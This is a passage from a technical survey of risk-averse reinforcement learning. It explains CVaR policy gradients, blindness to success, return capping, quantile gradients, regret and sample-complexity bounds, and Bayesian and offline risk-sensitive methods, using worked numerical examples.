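The Pong experiment did not test risk aversion, because its objective penalised scores above the target as much as scores below it, and the researchers switched off the game's usual random repetition of actions to make returns deterministic. The experiment is evidence that a network can learn from images to act differently for different stocks, which a CVaR agent also needs to do, but the only evidence that DηN can handle CVaR comes from the small grid experiment.

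### Spectral risk measures and newer operators

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so it can give the worst outcomes the most weight without ignoring the others. For the gamble that pays 20 or loses 30, an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.

Each CVaR in the mixture has its own threshold. For fixed thresholds, the agent minimises a weighted sum of shortfalls instead of a single shortfall. Finding the best thresholds is harder because there are several. Discounting is also less convenient, since a single stock can't rescale several thresholds at once. The agent can keep one stock per threshold, or track the reward so far together with the accumulated discount, as Bäuerle and Glauner did in 2021.

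*Beyond CVaR* uses distributional learning to find policies for static spectral measures. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) extends the approach to agents with separate networks for choosing and evaluating actions. It covers learning both through interaction and from a fixed dataset.

Other recent work changes the Bellman equation. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2025) considers objectives that depend on the distribution of the accumulated reward, and turns these problems into dynamic programs by "lifting" the decision process to one that works with distributions. Muni and colleagues object that the resulting Bellman operator has the same sparse feedback as Bäuerle and Ott's original method. For tasks of fixed length, *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) combines a running total with a lifted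 process and trains policies by gradient descent.

### Learned models that preserve risk

An agent can also learn a model of its environment and plan with it, instead of learning return distributions directly from experience. Many such methods reduce the work by modelling only what affects the agent's decisions. A model is sufficient for a risk-neutral agent if every policy has the same mean return in the model as in the real environment. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) proved in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that matching mean returns is not sufficient for any objective that depends on more than the mean.

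In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability each time it is taken. A model in which both actions always give 0 has the correct mean return for every policy. With γ = 0.5, however, the true return from taking the second action forever is spread evenly between −2 and 2, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1.8. An agent planning with the model would rate the two actions equally.

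The remedy is a model that reproduces every policy's entire return distribution. Kastner and colleagues proved that a policy optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment for any risk measure. Their main analysis compares only policies that depend on the current state, so it excludes those that also use the running total of rewards, which static CVaR may require. Matching complete distributions is also impractical, because describing one can take infinitely many numbers. Their practical version instead matches a chosen set of statistics, such as the first few moments, so the designer must decide before training which risk measures the model should support.

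## Policy gradients that train on the worst episodes

Most of the methods so far learn a value or a distribution for each state and derive the policy from it, whereas a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a function with parameters θ, often a neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The agent follows this policy for a batch of episodes, then moves θ in the direction that raises the objective. For CVaR, that direction depends only on the worst episodes, and much of the later research is about how to learn from the others too.

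### The gradient of CVaR

For a return R, the gradient of the mean is

∇E[R] = E[R · g], where g = Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t).

The sum g is the score function of the episode. The transition probabilities drop out of it because they don't depend on θ. Moving θ in the direction of g makes the episode's actions more likely, and the update gives more weight to episodes with high returns than to those with low returns.

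The CVaR version follows from the threshold formula, b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/α, which is highest when b is the VaR. A small change in b makes no difference there, so only the policy's effect on the shortfall counts:

∇CVaR = average of (R − VaR) · g over the worst fraction α of episodes.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived this formula in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* by differentiating the tail average and tracking how the edge of the tail moves as θ changes.

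Suppose an agent takes the gamble from the first section (20 with probability 0.9, −30 otherwise) with probability p, and a sure 10 the rest of the time. At α = 0.2 its CVaR is 10 − 20p, so the slope in p is −20. With p = 0.5, losses make up 5% of episodes and the VaR is 10. The other tail episodes return exactly 10, so they have zero weight. A loss has weight −30 − 10 = −40 and a score function of 1/p = 2, so the gradient is 0.05 × (−40) × 2/0.2 = −20, which matches the slope.

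In an ordinary policy gradient, a programmer may subtract any constant from the returns to reduce noise, but here the constant has to be the VaR. In this example the true slope is −20, but averaging R · g over the worst fifth of episodes without subtracting the VaR gives −30. If every return were 100 lower, the true slope would be the same, but the naive average would be +70 and would push the agent towards the gamble. Tamar and colleagues showed that the naive estimate stays wrong however many episodes the agent collects, and that its error can be arbitrarily large.

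### Scaling up on five episodes in a hundred

The estimate needs only the returns and the policy's own action probabilities. The agent doesn't store a value for every state or solve a Bellman equation, so the method suits problems far too large for a table. Tamar and colleagues used it for Tetris, whose 10-by-20 board has about 10⁶⁰ patterns of filled cells. They scored 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once, so waiting for a big clearance could bring more points but was risky. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR agent had a lower average score but a higher CVaR than an ordinary policy-gradient agent. It avoided building deep wells, which bring extra points only if the right piece arrives in time.

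However, the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Tamar and colleagues proved that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Their proof requires batches that grow over time, because estimating the VaR from N episodes biases the gradient by order 1/√N. It also assumes continuous returns. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, proved local convergence for related methods that combine the mean with CVaR, and tested them on an optimal stopping problem.

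Policies trained with this method also tend to have no memory of past rewards. The formula allows policies that use the whole history, but the Tetris policy used only the current state. It therefore could not adjust its actions to the total reward so far, which optimizing static CVaR can require.

The largest practical drawback is how much data these methods need. At α = 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes has five in the worst 5%, but only four affect the update, because the fifth-lowest return is the estimated VaR and so has zero weight. At α = 0.01 with 200 episodes, only one affects the update. Tamar and colleagues tested that setting in Tetris with importance sampling, which draws bad episodes more often and reduces their weight to compensate. Learning was more than twice as fast as without it.

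### Blindness to success

The weight R − VaR is never positive, so the gradient makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces the actions in good ones. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues called the resulting failure "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Suppose that early in training, 90 of 100 episodes wander and return −30, while ten reach the goal and return 10. At α = 0.05, the worst five all return −30, and so does the episode that sets the VaR, so every weight is zero. The agent has found the goal ten times, but the policy doesn't change, so the next batch looks much the same.

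Greenberg and colleagues call a flat lower tail like this a tail barrier. If a fraction β of a policy's returns share the lowest value and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping the barrier within n updates of N episodes each is at most n · exp(−2N(β − α)²). With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per update, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because the agent then estimates the uninformative VaR more accurately.

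Their main example is the Guarded Maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, for up to 32 steps. The short path crosses a zone where a guard, present in 20% of episodes, charges a random fee averaging 32 points. The fee averages 6.4 over all episodes but about 76 over the worst 5%, so the long path has the higher CVaR. An agent using Tamar and colleagues' gradient took the long path in up to half the episodes in a batch, but it failed to learn that path because none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%.

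CeSoR, introduced in 2022, addresses these problems with a changing risk level and a sampler. The risk level starts at 1, where training uses every episode, and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training. The sampler learns which conditions produce bad returns, such as a guard being present, and creates them more often. Importance weights correct for this oversampling. In the maze, the agent took the short path with the changing risk level alone and failed to learn from successful episodes with the sampler alone. With both, it learned to take the long path.

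CeSoR also beat the baselines in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. With α = 0.01, it reduced the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. The plain CVaR gradient did worse than a risk-neutral agent, even on CVaR. CeSoR's main limitation is that the trainer must be able to control the conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

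### Return capping

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count any return R above a cap C as C. The agent then maximises the mean of min(R, C). They proved that if C is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises this capped mean also maximises CVaR. A policy's worst fraction α of episodes can contribute at most α times the best CVaR to the capped mean, and the other episodes can contribute at most (1 − α)C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any other policy that maximises the capped mean must reach them too.

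To give feedback during the episode, they replace the reward at step t by

min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C),

where R_t is the total reward so far. Without discounting, this is the redistributed reward that Muni and colleagues later used for tabular Q-learning. The state includes the running total, so unlike the Tetris agent, this one can remember past rewards.

If C equals the current policy's VaR, the exact gradient of the capped mean is α times the CVaR gradient, so capping alone doesn't change the direction of learning. The improvement comes partly from lower noise, since the agent can use all its episodes to learn a value function and can credit individual actions. But in the example with 90 wandering episodes, a cap of −30 would make the ten successes count as −30 too, so the gradient would still be zero.

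The method therefore also needs a floor for the cap. After each update the cap moves part of the way towards the current policy's VaR, but never below the floor. With a floor of −25, the ten successes would count as −25 and the agent would have something to learn from. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe floor, because it can't exceed the VaR of the best policy. Mead and colleagues usually set the floor slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

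If the floor is too low, the cap can get stuck below the value it needs to reach. In the earlier two-stage problem, the agent receives 0 or 10 and then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble for −5 or 15. At α = 0.5, an agent with a cap below 5 declines the gamble after a first reward of 0. Its VaR and CVaR are then both 0, and the low VaR keeps the cap low. With a cap between 5 and 15, the agent gambles after 0 and takes the sure 0 after 10. Its VaR is then 10, so the cap moves to 10, and it achieves the best possible CVaR of 2.5. Doing nothing has a CVaR of 0 here, so a floor just above that would still leave the cap stuck.

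Mead and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared return capping to applying PPO only to the worst episodes, with the same number of environment steps for each.

| Task | α | Return capping | PPO on the worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game, six bets | 0.2 | Higher CVaR | Lower CVaR |
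| Car on a road network | 0.05 | Learned to reach the goal | Similar in 6 of 8 runs, goal not reached in 2 |
| Guarded Maze, continuous positions | 0.05 | Long path in 6 of 6 runs | Long path in 2, short path in 1, goal not reached in 3 |
| Guarded Maze, grid | 0.2 | Long path | Long path, after about twice as many steps |
| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | Good landings on the safe side | Safe side, but too cautious to improve |

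The original CVaR gradient did worse still. It learned to bet almost nothing in the betting game, never reached the goal in the continuous maze, and found no successful policy in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In Lunar Lander, landing on the right earned a random bonus with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. The bonus's CVaR at α = 0.2 is about −70, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left.

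Results in the mazes depended heavily on the floor. On the grid, the long path returns about −4, while the short path averages about 4 but has a CVaR of about −40. The theoretically correct cap is therefore −4, but when Mead and colleagues used it as the floor, agents tended to settle on the short path. The objective still favours the long path, since the short path's capped mean is about −12, but agents find the short path first, and it is already much better than wandering. A low floor makes both paths look equally good for a while, so the agent keeps exploring.

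In Lunar Lander, by contrast, the usual low floor did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead set the floor to the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and training that policy took another 400,000 steps. The theorem doesn't determine which floor to use, so a designer has to choose one for each new problem.

### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad ending

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, multiply each reward by the probability, as of that moment, that the episode will end at or below the VaR. The original CVaR gradient instead uses or discards whole episodes. Suppose two episodes reach the same state with the same running total, and only one later crashes. The original gradient uses only the one that crashes, although the early decisions in both were equally good. Under Kim and Min's method, if the probability is 0.3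 when the two episodes separate, the reward just received gets a weight of 0.3 in both.

This leaves the objective unchanged because, by the tower property, averaging a reward times its predicted tail probability gives the same result as averaging it over the episodes that end in the tail. For a policy that depends only on the current state, the prediction needs only the next state and the running total relative to the VaR. A second model can learn to make it by binary classification on completed episodes.

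The weights also depend on the policy, because an action can move an episode into or out of the tail. Treating the weighted rewards as ordinary rewards would ignore this, and in the one-decision gamble it would reproduce the naive gradient, which can point the wrong way. Kim and Min's update therefore has two correction terms, one for the changing VaR and one for the changing predictions. In the gamble, the first term adds the VaR baseline that the naive gradient lacks, if the term's multiplier has the right value.

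The reformulation is exact if the probability of a return exactly equal to the VaR is zero. Otherwise, the error in α times CVaR can be as large as the absolute value of the VaR times that probability. In the example with 90 wandering episodes, this limit is 30 × 0.9 = 27, so the theory does not rule out a large error when the tail is flat.

Kim and Min's Q-learning method, from the section on running totals, applies the same idea to action values. They also proved a policy improvement theorem, which states that if the agent switches to the best action under its exact tail probabilities and tail values, the best CVaR it can reach by choosing its starting budget never falls, at any α. The policy-gradient version has no comparable guarantee against getting stuck. The Q-learning agent draws its starting budget from a normal distribution around its current best estimate, and the spread shrinks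 during training, so that the agent tries both bold and careful play at first and doesn't settle too early on cautious behaviour.

### Quantile gradients

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels below α. VaR has a Bellman equation, which lets the method learn from every transition, so the paper combines two gradient estimates for the same goal, the original CVaR gradient with weight 1 − ω and a quantile gradient with weight ω. The average of these VaRs is the policy's true CVaR because they all belong to that one policy, whereas the best VaRs in the section on quantiles can come from different policies.

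The quantile part works as follows:

- A network learns the quantiles of the policy's future return from each state. It outputs the lowest quantile and a series of non-negative increments, so a higher level never has a lower quantile.
- For each episode, the algorithm draws a level between 0 and α and takes the matching quantile of the return as a target.
- After each reward, it updates the target and the level in the same way as the Q-learning agent for VaR does when it acts.
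- It credits each action according to whether the reward plus a randomly drawn quantile of the next state's return meets the target.

At level 0.1, the plain quantile loss gives an action a credit of 0.1 for meeting the target and −0.9 for missing it. Successful episodes therefore push the policy towards the actions that led to them, which the CVaR gradient alone never does directly. The running total is needed only to calculate these credits during training, and the final policy depends only on the current state.

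Luo and Delage don't know whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting policy. They therefore shrink ω to zero, so training ends with the original CVaR gradient and its local guarantee.

The experiments compared the quantile method with the original gradient, return capping, predictive weighting and a 2024 method that mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. Each update used only 20 episodes, and each curve averaged ten runs. In a grid maze at α = 0.1, only two episodes per batch fell in the tail, and the original gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Predictive weighting improved at first and then failed. Return capping earned high returns but took the safe path in only some runs, while the quantile method settled on that path quickly.

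In Lunar Lander at α = 0.2, only the quantile method came close to always landing on the safe side, and it had the highest CVaR. Predictive weighting failed again. The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 300 steps, earning 1 point per step. To the right of a line, each step's reward also included noise with a standard deviation of 10. The original gradient learned slowly but avoided the noisy region. Return capping and predictive weighting earned high returns but didn't reliably avoid the region. The quantile method earned high returns and reliably avoided it.

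These results favour the quantile method, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, in the maze, Luo and Delage set return capping's cap to the VaR of the best policy, the setting that had worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Second, only the maze clearly tests whether the agent will accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk. The extra noise in the other two tasks averages zero, so an agent can avoid it without giving up any bonus. Mead and colleagues had added the 70-point bonus in Lunar Lander because, without it, landing on the left could be best for both the mean and CVaR.

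### Convergence with a learned return distribution

Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, learn the distribution of total cost for each state and action under the current policy, instead of selecting episodes. Their method then calculates how a small change in θ would move probability from some costs to others, and derives the gradient of CVaR from that. The same calculation works for other coherent risk measures. In practice, the algorithm stores probabilities over a fixed grid of possible costs.

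They proved that, for this grid approximation, the algorithm finds a policy whose CVaR gradient is smaller than any chosen tolerance in a finite number of updates, even if its estimates of the distributions are inexact. In a cliff-walking problem with random movement, the algorithm found the best policy with far fewer updates and samples than Tamar and colleagues' method. The analysis assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite and that policies use only the current state.

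However, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the example with 90 wandering episodes, a small change to the policy would leave the worst 5% of returns at −30. The exact gradient is therefore zero, and the policy would meet the theorem's criterion for success. Learning the distribution reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the plateau that causes blindness to success.

### Training language models

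Some researchers use risk objectives to help language models solve more problems, whereas the other methods in this section aim to protect an agent from its worst outcomes. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consider training on problems whose answers a program can check. They argue that methods that maximise the mean reward, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), concentrate on outputs the model already finds likely and neglect rare but informative lines of reasoning, so the outputs lose variety and reasoning improves only a little. They propose optimising a risk measure instead of the mean.

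## Unknown transition probabilities: what risk-averse learning costs in data

Most of the convergence theorems so far describe what an agent learns after unlimited experience. They don't establish how many episodes the agent needs, or how it should behave while its estimates of the transition probabilities are still poor. A risk-averse agent can treat this uncertainty either as a reason to explore or as another risk to avoid.

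### Regret and sample complexity

The earlier regret bounds concerned nested risk and quantiles. For static CVaR over K episodes, regret is

Regret(K) = Σ [best CVaR − CVaR of the policy used in episode k], with the sum over k from 1 to K.

The best CVaR here is the highest that any policy can reach, including policies with memory. Each term of the regret depends on the policy and not on how the episode turned out. A policy therefore adds the same regret whether its episode goes well or badly, and an optimal policy always adds none.

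Sample complexity is the number of samples the agent needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose score is within ε of the best. Losses during learning don't count. Researchers often study it with a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action, so the agent never has to reach a rare state by itself. A regret bound also gives a sample complexity bound, because if the average regret per episode is at most ε, a policy picked at random from the K that the agent used is, on average, within ε of the best.

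### Why rare outcomes cost data

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proved the first lower bounds on regret for static CVaR. The proof compares slot machines that pay either 0 or 1. If a machine pays 0 with probability α, the worst fraction α of its plays all pay 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it instead pays 0 with probability α − d, a fraction d/α of those worst plays pay 1, so its CVaR is d/α.

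With α = 0.05 and d = 0.005, the machines fail 5% and 4.5% of the time, and their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. The standard error of an observed 5% failure rate falls to 0.005, the difference between the two failure rates, after about 1,900 plays. If two machines instead pay 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, their means also differ by 0.1, but the standard error of an observed mean falls to 0.1 after 25 plays.

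CVaR divides a small difference in probability by α, so to tell apart two CVaRs that differ by Δ, the agent must measure the probability of failure to within about αΔ. The low variance of a rare failure, only about α, partly offsets this. The agent therefore needs on the order of 1/(αΔ²) plays, compared with 1/Δ² to tell apart two means.

For a decision process with S states and A actions, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α below one half, the proof implies that every algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret is at least of the order of

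√(SAK/α).

The hard problems are trees that give a reward only at the end, so each path through the tree acts like a separate slot machine. At α = 0.05, a risk-averse agent needs about 20 times as many episodes on these problems as a risk-neutral agent to reach the same average regret.

### CVaR-UCBVI

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed, CVaR-UCBVI, learns a model and plans with the exact method of Bäuerle and Ott, which adds the remaining budget to the state. The agent does the following for each episode:

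- It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts of past transitions.
- Working backwards from the last step, it computes the lowest expected shortfall for every state and budget, and subtracts a bonus from the shortfall of each action. In the simplest version the bonus is √(L/N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state and L is a logarithmic term.
- It picks the starting budget b with the highest value of b − shortfall/α, then plays the episode while keeping track of its budget.

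With high probability, subtracting the bonus makes the estimated shortfall too low and the estimated CVaR too high. As with UCB-QRL, the agent either performs nearly as well as estimated or collects data that correct the overestimate. Halving an action's bonus takes four times as many tries of that action.

The simple bonus is the same for every budget. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward distributions, so it doesn't need to explore to learn how rewards change the budget. Adding the running total therefore requires hardly any more data, but it takes considerable computation. With rewards rounded to a grid, the running time grows as S²AHK² for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. For 10 states, 4 actions and 100,000 episodes of 10 steps, that is about 40 trillion operations, up to a constant factor.

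In 2022, Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for static CVaR, using models in which every unexplored state leads to the highest reward. The table leaves out logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with K.

| Result | Order of the regret |
|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | √(SAHK)/α |
| CVaR-UCBVI, bonus based on variance | √(SAK)/α |
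| The same, if returns are continuous | √(SAK/α) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(SAK/α) |

### Removing the continuity assumption

For returns that are not continuous, the 2023 bounds left a gap of √(1/α). At the correct threshold, at most a fraction α of episodes fall short, so the variance of the shortfall is at most α. But the agent uses an estimated threshold, and if the estimate is too high, shortfalls may be common and the variance is only guaranteed to be at most 1.

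To show that the estimate was close enough, Wang and colleagues had to assume that the return of every policy has a probability density above some positive minimum. This assumption excludes any problem with finitely many possible returns, including most of the examples in the earlier sections. In such problems, even unlimited samples may not determine where the threshold lies, as the section on quantiles explained.

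In August 2026, *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* removed the assumption without changing the algorithm. Its proof bounds the variance of the shortfall without needing the threshold to be near the quantile. Since rewards are never negative, a starting budget of 0 has no shortfall and scores 0. The agent picks the budget b with the highest score, so b − (estimated shortfall)/α is at least 0, and the estimated shortfall is at most αb, which is at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 never exceeds its mean, so the variance of the true shortfall is at most α plus the agent's estimation error, which shrinks with experience.

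The upper and lower bounds now agree on how regret grows with α when K is large. The upper bound also has terms of order (SAH·K^(1/4) + S²AH)/α. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, these terms dominate until K reaches about 6 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the theorem's explicit constants and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds K until about 8 trillion episodes. Regret can't exceed K when returns lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but a designer can't use the bound to decide how long to train.

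### Optimism about the whole distribution

An earlier optimistic method, from *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019), builds on distributional learning. In each action's estimated distribution of returns, it moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant.

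Suppose an agent has tried the gamble from the first section 100 times, winning 20 on 90 tries and losing 30 on the other 10. Its estimate of CVaR at α = 0.2 is −5. With c = 0.5, the agent moves 0.05 probability from −30 to 20, which halves the chance of losing and raises the estimate to 7.5. After 10,000 tries with the same loss rate, the shift is only 0.005 and the estimate is −3.75.

Keramati and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy in a tabular problem, these estimates converge and, if c is large enough, are at least as high as the true CVaR with high probability. They didn't prove that the agent finds the best policy or bound its regret. The agent chooses each action by its optimistic CVaR, the greedy rule that Lim and Malik later showed can fail. It also considers only stationary policies, which Keramati and colleagues acknowledge may be suboptimal.

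The method scales beyond tables. When a state may never recur exactly, a learned density model estimates how familiar it is and provides a substitute for n. Keramati and colleagues tested the method on machine replacement and on simulated treatments for type 1 diabetes and HIV. They report that it found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration methods.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

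Several papers from 2026 analyse a whole family of risk measures at once. An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) has the form

OCE[X] = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] },

where u is a concave utility function that never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero, or a kink whose slopes on either side include 1. CVaR's threshold formula is the case where u(t) is t/α for losses and 0 for gains. The steepest slope of u gives a rough guide to the cost of learning, because it limits how much a small change in a return can change the score.

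| Measure | u(t) | Steepest slope, if returns lie between 0 and H |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 1 |
| CVaR | t/α if t is negative, otherwise 0 | 1/α |
| ERM | (1 − exp(−βt))/β | exp(βH) |
| Worst case | −∞ if t is negative, otherwise 0 | No limit |

For static risk, Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, add the running total to the state and charge the agent at each step for the change in utility, much as Muni and colleagues do for CVaR. They proved that with a simulator, T steps and costs of at most 1 per step, a number of samples of the order of

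SA · T⁴ · L² / ε²

is enough to find a policy within ε of the best, where L is the steepest slope. For the mean, L is 1 and the bound matches the best possible rate. Checking the score of a policy chosen in advance takes a factor of T fewer samples, provided the policy changes smoothly with the running total.

For CVaR, L² is 1/α², whereas the regret bound for CVaR-UCBVI corresponds to 1/α. The general bound allows for the largest possible shortfall divided by α, while the analysis of CVaR-UCBVI also uses the fact that shortfalls are rare.

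Chávez and Li also consider control problems in which the designer knows how the state responds to each action and to a random disturbance, but not how the disturbance is distributed. The bound then contains T⁵ instead of T⁴, but it depends on how many dimensions the states and actions have instead of on how many states and actions there are. Each observed disturbance gives information about every state, so the problem can have infinitely many states.

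EVaR needs separate treatment because its formula includes a search over β, and the slope is unbounded over the full range of β. Chávez and Li restrict the range, which slightly reduces accuracy. They find that for measures of this kind, the required number of samples may not grow as 1/ε², the rate for the mean.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* studies nested risk with a simulator. It proves that a finite number of samples is enough if u is finite everywhere, and that otherwise no number is enough for all problems, except for utilities that reduce to the mean. The worst-case measure is one for which no number is enough. Suppose an action either always leads to a good state or fails to do so once in a million tries. The worst-case measure scores these two possibilities completely differently, but 10,000 tries would look the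 same in 99% of cases. With more tries, a rarer failure would be just as hard to detect. The one-in-a-million failure changes CVaR at α = 0.05 by only 0.00002 of the range of returns, so an agent using CVaR loses almost nothing by overlooking it. The same argument applies to the worst case over a whole episode.

ERM can be learned from samples, but this takes a lot of data. The best known bounds on the number of samples for its nested version grow with the square of exp(β/(1 − γ)). With rewards of up to 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, this square is about 485 million. There is also a lower bound that is exponential in the horizon, like the earlier one from Fei and colleagues. The agent may have to estimate the probability of a very rare bad outcome because the exponential gives that outcome an enormous weight.

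For nested CVaR, the paper states a lower bound that grows as 1/α², where an earlier one grew as 1/α. The 1/α² bound is hard to reconcile with the analysis of Wang and colleagues, in which about 1/(αε²) samples are enough to estimate the CVaR of a single bounded outcome to within a small ε. The nested Bellman equation can multiply a one-step error by at most 1/(1 − γ), so one can learn the nested values with a number of samples that grows only as 1/α when ε is small. If α is small enough, this is fewer samples than the 1/α² bound requires. A factor of 1/α is therefore the safer estimate of how much harder nested CVaR is to learn than the mean.

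### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from hospital records can't try an action to see what happens. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies this offline setting for both static and nested risk. Its algorithms resemble CVaR-UCBVI with the sign of the bonus reversed, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. The agent therefore prefers actions it has good evidence for.

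The result depends on a coverage number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take an action in a state and how often the dataset's policy took it. If the best policy always prescribes a treatment that the doctors chose 2% of the time, C* is at least 50. For static risk with K recorded episodes, the learned policy's score is within about

H² · L · √(C*S/K)

of the best, ignoring logarithms and the error from rounding the budget. For CVaR at α = 0.05, L is 20, so the bound requires 400 times as many episodes as for the mean.

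The corresponding bound for nested risk seems to be missing a factor. Suppose each of ten steps leads with probability 0.05 to a worse state and otherwise to a safe state where the agent collects a full reward. After ten bad steps, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which gives no reward. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.05, the score depends entirely on that choice, but only about one episode in ten trillion reaches it. If the recorded policy took both actions equally often, C* is 2, but a trillion episodes would probably contain no examples of either action. The bound would put the agent's error at about 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the agent could only guess. Static CVaR largely avoids this problem because a path this rare has almost no effect on the score.

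The paper also gives a lower bound for offline learning, but it is uninformative for cautious CVaR agents. Its utility factor is zero for CVaR unless α is above 1 − 1/(2H), which is 0.95 when H = 10 steps. The exponential factor it reports for entropic risk comes from a utility that rises more and more steeply with gains, as a risk-seeking agent's does.

### Risk aversion towards the model

A Bayesian agent assigns each candidate model a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes transitions. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the gamble's chance of losing is 5% or 15%. The gamble's mean is 17.5 in the first case and 12.5 in the second. An agent that applies CVaR at α = 0.2 only to its uncertainty about the mean scores the gamble at 12.5 and prefers it to a sure 10. An agent that applies CVaR to the return itself, which includes both uncertainty about the chance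 of losing and the randomness of the outcome, scores it at −5 and refuses. If more data show that the chance of losing is 5%, the scores rise to 17.5 and 7.5. The second agent still refuses because the gamble itself remains risky.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* examines when dynamic programming works with a risk measure over unknown models. A small example shows how it can fail. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and in each it can take a certain payoff of 2 or a project with an unknown mean payoff. That mean is fixed at either 0 or 10, with equal probability and independently in the two states.

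If the agent applies CVaR at α = 0.5 to each project separately, both score 0 and it takes the sure payments. But a policy that chooses the project in both states has an overall mean of 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and a CVaR of 2.5. The unknowns partly cancel across states, and a Bellman equation that scores each state separately does not account for this. If both projects depended on the same unknown, they would succeed or fail together, and the sure payments would be best.

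Robust planning, which assumes the worst candidate model, works with dynamic programming if the unknowns in different states can take their worst values together, a property called rectangularity. In the example, the worst case for the two projects is 0, so planning state by state correctly chooses the sure 2. If exactly one project pays 10, the overall mean is certain to be 5, but a planner that assumes the worst separately in each state still takes the 2. A robust agent can therefore be too cautious because it guards against combinations of errors that cannot occur.

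In 2021, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes instead made the agent's beliefs part of the state. In the gamble with an unknown chance of losing, one loss raises the probability of the 15% model from 0.5 to 0.75 and the predicted chance of another loss from 10% to 12.5%. The agent can calculate these changes in advance, so the problem becomes an MDP with known transition probabilities, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. This also gives information a value, because an action that reveals the true model helps the agent choose better afterwards.

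They applied static CVaR to the return of this larger process, so the tail includes episodes that go badly through chance or because the true model is unfavourable. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game against an adversary that distorts the probabilities within a budget, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead from the current belief. The argument that it is optimal relies on the flawed risk-level decomposition described earlier. Since the larger process is still an MDP, an exact planner could track the remaining reward budget instead. Its state would contain the original state, a belief and that budget, so exact planning would be feasible only for very small problems.

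### Exploring optimistically and acting cautiously

Optimistic and pessimistic agents can make opposite decisions under the same uncertainty. Suppose the agent that saw ten losses in 100 plays must choose between the gamble and a sure 5, with α = 0.2. An optimistic agent lowers the estimated loss probability by 0.05, scores the gamble at 7.5 and plays it, while a pessimistic agent raises the estimate by 0.05, scores the gamble at −17.5 and declines.

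If the true chance of losing is 5%, the gamble's CVaR is 7.5, but the pessimistic agent will never learn this because it collects no more data. If the true chance is 10%, the optimistic agent keeps playing until its shift falls below 0.04, which takes about 57 more plays, about six of which lose 30. In a simulator these losses waste only computing time, so a designer can train an optimistic agent there, but they may be unacceptable with real patients.

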